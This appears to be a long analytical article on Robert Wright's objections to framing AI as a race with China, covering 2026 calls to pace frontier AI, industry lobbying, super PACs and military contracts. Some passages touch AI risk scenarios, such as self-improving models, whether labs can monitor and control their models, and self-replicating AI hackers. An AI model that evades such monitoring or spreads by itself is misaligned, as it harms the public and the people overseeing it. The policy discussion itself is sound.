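Nathan Labenz gave Wright another argument for the plan on The Cognitive Revolution in June 2026, attributing the argument to people at Anthropic. Researchers may need help from very capable AI to make superhuman AI safe, so extra time just before AI surpasses humans is more useful than extra time now. A lab with a lead at that point can use it to be careful. Labenz believed that Anthropic expected this period to last perhaps three to six months, in 2028 or 2029, and he didn't like the odds. Wright replied that if the task was so delicate, it made more sense to slow down. He admitted that his own alternative, a reconciliation with China, would also be hard to get right.

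### Wright's objections

Wright told Lichtenberg that Amodei was sincere, "more than most of these people", but called the idea of an existential race with China a "suicidal ideology", partly because the losing side might attack. He took this point from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI. If superintelligence would let one country dominate all others, a country slightly behind would have a strong incentive to sabotage the leader's data centres by hacking or even bombing them.

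Hendrycks and his co-authors hoped that this danger would keep the peace, because a country that knew a dash for dominance would provoke sabotage might not attempt one. They called this mutually assured AI malfunction, after mutually assured destruction, in which nuclear powers do not attack each other because both would be destroyed. Wright, in *Mutually Assured AI Malfunction*, accepted the danger but doubted that it would keep anyone safe. A nuclear attack is hard to mistake for anything else, but the rules of an AI race are vaguer, and each side can misread what the other is doing. He suspected that the chip restrictions, which all three authors supported, threatened China more deeply than American officials realised.

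Amodei's plan makes this problem worse. He wants a long American lead for the sake of safety, but that is what China would have most reason to fear. Wright added that the lead need not be decisive, as long as both governments believe it is. Still, a government would bomb a data centre only if it were confident that it was losing and that losing was worse than war with a nuclear power. Secret sabotage requires less confidence and is more likely.

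Wright also extended his 2023 warning that the chip controls make a war over Taiwan more likely. China can now get the best chips from the island's TSMC factories only through a kind of black market, so it has less to lose if a war wrecks them. If the United States used those chips to get close to superintelligence, China might want to destroy the factories for that reason alone.

This argument shows that the controls make a war over Taiwan more likely, but not how much more likely. China has other reasons to avoid such a war, and its industry still buys plenty of ordinary chips from Taiwan. Amodei was answering a different objection, that the controls would drive China to make its own chips. He told ChinaTalk that China would probably catch up in 10 to 15 years, which would be too late to matter because the critical period would fall between 2026 and 2030. If his forecast is correct, Wright's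 worry about Taiwan becomes more serious, since in those years China would have few good chips of its own and the most to gain from stopping American progress.

Wright's third objection is that Americans have hardly examined the fear behind the plan, that China would use superintelligence to impose its system of government on the world. He suspects some projection, because the United States has itself invaded or sanctioned countries to change how they are governed. He told Rozenshtein that China had not invaded or bombed another country since 1979, while the United States had done so illegally at least once per president on average. In his view, an outside observer might not find it obvious which country should dominate AI. Wright did not want China to win either, and preferred a balance.

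China's record counts against the idea that it is bent on conquest, but it is weak evidence of what any government would do with overwhelming power. Wright has acknowledged that Xi Jinping has concentrated power in his own office and that China sometimes bullies its neighbours. Amodei's argument also does not depend entirely on this fear, since he wants a lead to have time for safety work as well. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What*, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in AI models would turn into military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter.

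Rozenshtein, who has since joined Anthropic, told Wright that even the most extreme hawks would be glad to cooperate with China if they could. The nuclear strategists of the early Cold War would also have liked to get rid of all the bombs, but they had no way to make cooperation hold when each side could gain by cheating. This is the same problem as in the table, except that no one can impose the fine.

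Wright agreed with Rozenshtein about how large a change of attitude was required, and said it would take more cognitive empathy in both countries. That empathy might make an agreement easier to reach, but it would not help either government verify that the other was keeping it. Still, Rozenshtein's point supports caution about relying on a treaty more than it supports going faster. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, for example, Zvi agrees with Amodei about export controls but rejects his commitment to racing.

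### The calls to slow down in 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic published a paper on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones. The company wrote that it might become necessary to slow down or pause, and proposed to study what that would take. Wright thought the paper was valuable but was astonished that Anthropic was only starting this study now. He told Lichtenberg that Amodei "above all" had predicted this moment for years, and asked whether Anthropic had spent even a hundred dollars on a plan for global coordination. He wondered whether the reason was financial, since the company was about to sell shares at a valuation of nearly a trillion dollars. Anthropic declined to comment.

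Labenz told Wright that people had worked on the problem for years. Some had proposed ways to track where chips are, or to make data centres report whether they are training a new model or running an old one. Those ideas lost momentum after Donald Trump won the 2024 election. This answers the complaint as it applies to the field, but it does not show that Anthropic had its own plan.

Amodei had already begun to change his public position. Earlier, he had wanted transparency laws first and binding rules later. *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up*, in Hashim's newsletter Transformer, objected that California had taken almost three years after ChatGPT's launch to pass a fairly light transparency law, far too slow for the dangers Amodei described. In June Amodei wrote that such measures "are not enough", although they had "felt like all that was possible", and that Mythos had made AI's power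 and risks undeniable.

On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They explained that each company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" its progress. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Of the 1,134 names on a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved that day, 533 are from Anthropic and 330 are from OpenAI.

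The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) noted the complaint that these people were asking Washington to stop work they could stop themselves. The table shows why stopping on their own would be hard, but it does not justify asking for so little. Two days after the letter appeared, Wright (2026) and Holly Elmore of the campaign group PauseAI US discussed whether it was "too small an ask", and why so many people who worry about AI safety are also hawks on China. Amodei fits that description. Shortly before the letter, he had again warned of authoritarian governments with AI models "more powerful than those built by the US" (Willison, 2026).

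The Hugging Face break-in changed what some leaders were willing to say. Axios reported that Altman told an interviewer it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that the industry might have to pace AI development so society could prepare. OpenAI paused training for two weeks. On 6 September Pachocki wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who grasps the stakes (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Two days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. In a post, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (reproduced in Mok, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, 2026).

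That Saturday, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He said that a pause had made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the dangers from the weak models of the time. He argued that they could now learn a great deal, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that each company give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits with their governments' support, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators that access.

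By September, three months after Wright's complaint, Anthropic's leader, Amodei, had published at least the outline of a plan. Global coordination was the last part and the one he hedged most. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported pacing the same day, according to Parekh. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, had spoken against it two days earlier. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with Trump, who was treating AI as a contest to win.

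Altman went into more detail in the interview that Fortune published on 15 September, saying that OpenAI should not train or release a model unless it could make a credible case that people could monitor and control it. He wanted common standards for all the labs, and he thought the United States and China should cooperate on safety rules while competing for the lead. This was close to what Wright had hoped to hear from him in 2023. But OpenAI had released Astra less than two weeks earlier, and of the steps Altman described, only the training pauses had slowed the company down.

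At the end of November Amodei made his proposal more specific, saying that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it in research on improving later models. Parekh (2026) adds that Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, and that Amodei wants the law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every company. The legal wait is longer than Anthropic's own, as the table would suggest, because a company can accept a longer wait if its rivals have to wait too. Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 percent in early trading that day, so investors did not treat the delay as a serious loss.

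Some critics thought it was hardly a delay. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compared Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. Two weeks earlier, Leicht (2026) had pointed out in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody had settled what pacing means or how to enforce it.

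In the November essay, Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believed authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wanted to keep the export controls while Washington pursued talks with Beijing, and he welcomed a new hotline for the two governments to report AI incidents. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, approved of the direction but thought that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower work, much longer than America's lead over China. He would pause research as soon as possible, try hard to negotiate a slowdown with Beijing, and resume only if the talks failed. Amodei's plan can work without China only if a year or two of extra care is enough.

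## Lobbying and the argument from competition with China

Wright accepts that Amodei sincerely fears China, but he has been harder on Altman. In early 2025 he began to argue that some of Silicon Valley's China hawkism, the view that China is a grave threat the United States must confront and outcompete, is a lobbying tactic. He argued in his May 2025 post about Altman and ChatGPT that if AI companies can persuade Washington that everything depends on "winning the AI race against China", it is more likely to give them subsidies and other support, and less likely to pass laws that would slow them down.

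Wright called this "just a hypothesis" because he could not know what Altman was thinking, and he applied it to only some of the alarm about China. The hypothesis does not settle whether China is dangerous, since a claim can be both useful to the person making it and true.

### Altman's statements, 2017 to 2025

Altman cited competition with China to ask for government money long before ChatGPT existed. According to a New Yorker report repeated in Transformer's 2026 history, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, he told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in public funding to keep pace. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

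China was a minor theme when Altman asked the Senate in 2023 for a licensing agency and controls with global effect. By July 2024 it was close to the centre of his argument. *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’* (Ma, 2024) summarises an op-ed that Altman published that month in The Washington Post. Altman wrote that either the United States and its allies would spread the benefits of AI, or authoritarian governments would use it to tighten their hold on power, and that there was "no third option". He wanted an American-led coalition to protect its technology from theft, build far more data centres and power plants, and set rules for exports and foreign investment. His fourth step was global agreement on norms, perhaps through a body like the one that coordinates internet domain names. He said this would require continuing dialogue with China. He still wanted global governance,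 but it now came after three steps meant to keep the coalition ahead.

In March 2025 OpenAI answered a White House request for advice on its AI Action Plan. The company's head of global policy, Lehane (2025), warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and proposed that AI companies work with the federal government on a "purely voluntary" basis. Participating companies would be protected from state laws on the safety of frontier models. Lehane gave the example of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to test their most powerful models before releasing them. Altman had asked the Senate for much the same requirement less than two years earlier.

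This reversal is better evidence for Wright's hypothesis than any answer he got from ChatGPT, but it could have other explanations. Trump had just cancelled Joe Biden's executive order on AI, and a company that wants to influence a government tends to ask for things the government might grant. The Chinese company DeepSeek had also released R1, a reasoning model that Lehane judged to be no better than several American ones. Someone who had always worried about China had more reason to worry in March 2025 than in May 2023.

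### The ChatGPT test

Wright reasoned that if companies talk about China to win favours, the ones that talk about it most should also ask for the most. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all answered the same White House request, so his staff gave ChatGPT the three submissions and asked it to rank them separately by how much each stressed the need to beat China and how much each appealed for government support, "either via subsidies or via loose regulation". OpenAI came first in both rankings. ChatGPT cited OpenAI's repeated references to the Communist Party and DeepSeek, and its requests for liability protection, tax credits, loans and government guarantees.

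Wright presented the result as a joke, with gold medals for OpenAI, and called the test "rough and ready", but it is still weaker evidence than he suggested. With three companies, two unrelated rankings would have the same winner a third of the time. They would match completely one time in six, because there are only six possible orders, so even a perfect match would have been weak evidence.

Wright showed the second places only to paying subscribers, but the free part of the post strongly suggests what they were. OpenAI came first on both lists, and Wright says the second places might look like trouble for his hypothesis. He nevertheless calls the result "remarkably nuanced confirmation", because he had often said that Amodei's China hawkism was more ideological and less opportunistic than Altman's. Presumably ChatGPT put Anthropic second for stressing China and Google second for seeking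 support.

Wright had drawn this distinction before the test, so he did not invent it to explain away the result. But he had predicted that the companies would appear in the same order on both lists, with no exception for Anthropic. If Anthropic is allowed as an exception, the test only compares OpenAI with Google to see whether the one that says more about China also asks for more. That comparison could have counted against him, but it would favor him half the time by luck.

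Both scores also came from the same documents. A company that mentions China in every request will rank high for stressing China, and if it makes many requests it will rank high for lobbying too. Someone who sincerely thinks the country must win a race with China might write exactly the same document, because they would ask for help to win it. A better test would compare executives' speeches with their companies' lobbying disclosures, include more companies, and have several readers score the texts with the names removed. ChatGPT was summarising three public documents and had no inside knowledge of OpenAI's motives, so it makes no difference that OpenAI built the model that criticised it.

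### What the companies asked for

In OpenAI's submission, Lehane tied each of the company's main requests to China. He objected to the "781 and counting" AI bills before state legislatures, partly because such laws are easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones. The Washington Times (2025) quotes him as saying that the right to train AI on copyrighted work was "a matter of national security", because Chinese developers would use the material anyway. He wanted to keep American AI out of China but sell it nearly everywhere else, so he proposed moving more countries into the group with the freest access to American chips and removing the limits on how many those countries could buy.

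Google also asked for federal rules to override state AI laws and for freedom to train on copyrighted work. It complained that existing export rules burdened American cloud companies.

Anthropic (2025) wrote of maintaining American "dominance" and asked for tighter export controls. It wanted to stop sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the existing limits. It also wanted to lower the limit on orders that many other countries could place without review, which was then 1,700 advanced chips, worth about $40 million. Unlike OpenAI, it accepted that the law should require developers like itself to test for critical national security risks from AI systems if evidence showed that such risks existed. It asked the government to keep the AI Safety Institute, which could help gather that evidence.

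But Anthropic had plenty to gain from its own requests. It asked for 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by 2027. It also asked the government to find every task in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video, and to add AI to it. Stricter chip controls would hurt Chinese competitors, while Nvidia would lose most of the sales. Wright's second question was about subsidies and loose regulation, so it left out restrictions on rivals. If ChatGPT had counted those, Anthropic might have looked less restrained.

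### How the argument spread

The "But China" argument holds that the United States cannot slow or regulate AI because China would then win the race. It predates the current AI boom. Transformer dates the fear of losing an AI race to 2017, when China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, who had jogged in Tiananmen Square in 2016 while courting the Chinese government, told the Senate that limits on innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make America fall behind. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI".

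Some people in the industry have spoken openly about how well the argument works. Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* reports that Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, described conversations in Washington in which officials supported regulation at first, then said American companies needed to succeed once he brought up China. The article also reports that Meta spent more than $85 million on the American Edge Project, a group whose advertisements called AI regulation "pro-China legislation".

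Transformer's history also shows companies using the same premise to support opposite policies. Anthropic says that the United States must beat China and should therefore deny it chips. Nvidia, which sells the chips, says that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Under Biden the race was a reason for strict controls, and under Trump it became a reason to remove regulations and export American technology as widely as possible. If companies began with the danger from China and worked out the best response, their conclusions would not match their business interests so closely. This pattern covers many companies over almost a decade, so it is much stronger evidence than one afternoon of using ChatGPT. It does not prove that anyone is lying, because people easily convince themselves that their company's interests are also their country's.

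Transformer acknowledges that some who tell this story are "true believers with legitimate concerns". It also discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, supported RAND and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, two research organisations that influenced Biden's controls. The article criticises that side of the debate too, so the connection does not obviously distort its account.

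### Super PACs and paid influencers

Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, in August 2025. Fortune reported that the network had a planned budget of $100 million and would support friendly candidates in both parties and oppose those it saw as holding the industry back. According to Transformer, the network's stated aims include fighting policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

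Wright wrote in April 2026 that Brockman had donated $50 million to Leading the Future, but campaign filings at the time showed $25 million, half of it from his wife. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page that tracks the network's money, lists $12.5 million each from Greg and Anna Brockman on 12 September 2025. NOTUS found the same amounts in the committee's filing. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) shows no further gift from them by the end of March, less than three weeks before Wright's post. Wright may have counted a pledge, since Attack of the Fanboy, citing Wired, reported that the couple had promised another $25 million for 2026. He may also have mistakenly included the $25 million they gave to a pro-Trump super PAC. His point holds even with the lower figure, because Brockman's largest political donation before 2025 was $5,400.

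Brockman says he donates for the sake of OpenAI's mission. According to Gizmodo, he told Wired that "the most important thing" was to get the technology right and make it benefit everyone.

Most of the evidence connecting this money to fear of China concerns Build American AI, an affiliated group that does not have to disclose its donors. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes a Wired report by Taylor Lorenz, who learned of the group's campaign when a marketing agency tried to recruit her. Agencies offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's technological rise as a threat. A staff member at one agency told Lorenz that the aim was to shift public debate subtly. The group's director, Nathan Leamer, told the New York Post that people who spread "AI doomerism" were ignoring its main consequence, that America would fall behind.

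Lorenz's report is the closest match to Wright's hypothesis, because it describes an industry group paying to make people more afraid of China while campaigning for lighter regulation. But people also pay to spread messages they believe. OpenAI's president helps fund the network, but that does not mean Altman devised its campaigns.

The network's election advertising had much less to do with China. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one advertisement praising a Democrat in Utah because he "fought back against MAGA" and another praising a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". Such advertisements help elect useful politicians without persuading voters of anything about AI. The China argument is more useful with officials, who have to justify their decisions by the national interest.

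Anthropic has funded the other side. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Amodei gave $1 million to Public First, a rival network that supports tighter regulation. Anthropic gave millions more to an associated non-profit, on condition that the money not be spent on elections. The two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million for and against Alex Bores, a New York candidate who had sponsored a state AI safety law. As public anger about data centres and jobs grew, the networks mostly stayed out of close races in the general election.

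Anthropic's position is evidence against any version of the hypothesis that treats hawkishness toward China as a cover for avoiding regulation. In July 2025, after the White House published its Action Plan, Anthropic called for strict export controls and for transparency standards in AI development. A company that only wanted to avoid regulation would not have asked for these. Anthropic could still gain from both, since safety rules might cost its rivals more than they cost a company that already spends heavily on safety.

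### Military contracts

AI companies also have an interest in selling to the armed forces. Transformer reports that Scale AI and the defence contractor Palantir urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China, and that both won large contracts. In November 2024, when Anthropic and Meta agreed to let the US military use their models, Wright wrote an essay called "AI Surrenders to the Military Industrial Complex". Scientific American reports that Anthropic offered Claude on a Palantir platform cleared for information up to "secret".

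Some readers were surprised that a company known for safety would do this. Wright told Labenz on The Cognitive Revolution that they should have read Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, published a few weeks earlier, which had described a struggle between democracies and autocracies. On this account, Amodei already held the beliefs that led Anthropic to take the contract. Wright, who grew up in a military family, objects to how the United States uses its military, not to armies as such. In a March 2026 essay on the Iran war and the AI companies, quoted in New Savanna's *A Confluence of Crazies* (2026), he listed military interventions, arms supplies and economic sanctions among American policies that "kill or immiserate millions and millions of people".

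Amodei later gave some evidence of his sincerity. The Pentagon wanted AI companies to allow use of their models for "all lawful purposes". Amodei refused uses that he thought would make America more like its autocratic adversaries, which put valuable government business at risk for Anthropic. OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed to loosen their safeguards for the Pentagon's unclassified systems. Amodei's refusal supports Wright's distinction between him and the others better than the second places in Wright's test do.

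### Hawks outside the companies

In April 2026 Wright turned to people whose hawkish views are harder to explain by company profits. In *The new Blob is even scarier than the old one*, Wright (2026) complained that the US foreign policy establishment, which he calls the Blob, was thinking less creatively about AI than an earlier generation had about nuclear weapons. His first example was Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk, who had dismissed the idea that the United States and China should discuss the dangers of Mythos, arguing that states will always want to hack each other and that the problem was not like a pandemic.

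Wright replied that it was very much like one. He said terrorists or criminals might get hold of self-replicating AI hackers that could damage power grids and banks in many countries, or one government might mistake a technical failure for a cyberattack and strike back. Both dangers are non-zero-sum, so both countries had reason to cooperate. This only partly answers Schneider, because each country would still have an interest in spying on the other. Even so, governments could agree to keep certain tools from criminals, or to call each other before retaliating.

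Wright also criticised two former Biden officials, Ben Buchanan and Michael Sulmeyer, who discussed Mythos on ChinaTalk without mentioning any international agreement. Buchanan doubted that international norms would hold and said that building an American lead was "near and dear to my heart". A third former official, Chris McGuire, wanted tighter chip controls. Wright reminded them that Richard Nixon had signed a treaty limiting missile defences because the superpowers were safer if each remained vulnerable to the other. When Palantir announced a new era of deterrence built on AI, Wright objected that deterrence requires knowing who attacked you, and the source of a cyberattack is often unclear.

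This criticism is in tension with the lobbying hypothesis. If security officials reached the same view of China independently, the companies did not have to invent it. Tarun Chhabra, who coordinated technology policy on Biden's National Security Council before joining Anthropic, gave the officials' reasons in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*. He said that Chinese technology companies had stopped resisting the security services after the businessman Jack Ma disappeared from public view, so the Chinese army could be expected to use whatever those companies built. He believed that China was planning for a war with the United States, and that AI was already making cyberattacks cheap. He granted that China would learn to make its own chips anyway, but thought it would be much closer to catching up with the United States if it had been able to buy foreign ones.

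Chhabra now has a stake in a lab, but he helped make this policy before he had one. Government and industry do overlap, however. A commission led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had called for tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment in 2021. The officials are therefore not entirely independent witnesses, although China's military buildup was evident to people with no funding from AI companies.

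Wright was less suspicious of people who agreed with him. He cited Nvidia's Jensen Huang as someone who had called for dialogue with China about Mythos, without mentioning that Nvidia wants to sell chips there. If OpenAI's interests are a reason to doubt its warnings about China, the same applies to Nvidia's reassurances, and both companies' arguments should be judged on their evidence.

### Telling motive from belief

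A company's claims about China are most useful as evidence of sincerity when acting on them costs it money. Anthropic says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off customers linked to the Chinese Communist Party. This is better evidence than its support for chip controls, which cost it little. A company that sincerely feared Chinese theft would also accept strict rules on guarding its models, even if they slowed its products. Anthropic asked for new federal security standards for the data centres used to train and run AI models. OpenAI proposed security requirements for data centres abroad, but said that any controls on model weights, the numbers that make a trained model work, should be balanced against selling American AI to the world.

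How executives respond when the facts about China change would also help show whether they sincerely fear a race to superintelligence. Transformer argues that China's main AI strategy focuses on using AI throughout the economy and does not mention superintelligence, and that Beijing has not gathered the country's computing power into one national project. People who sincerely fear a race should want to know whether this is right, and should worry less if it is. They should also welcome a slowdown that both countries could verify. Such an agreement would hurt a company that merely found the race useful, because it would remove the best argument against regulation.
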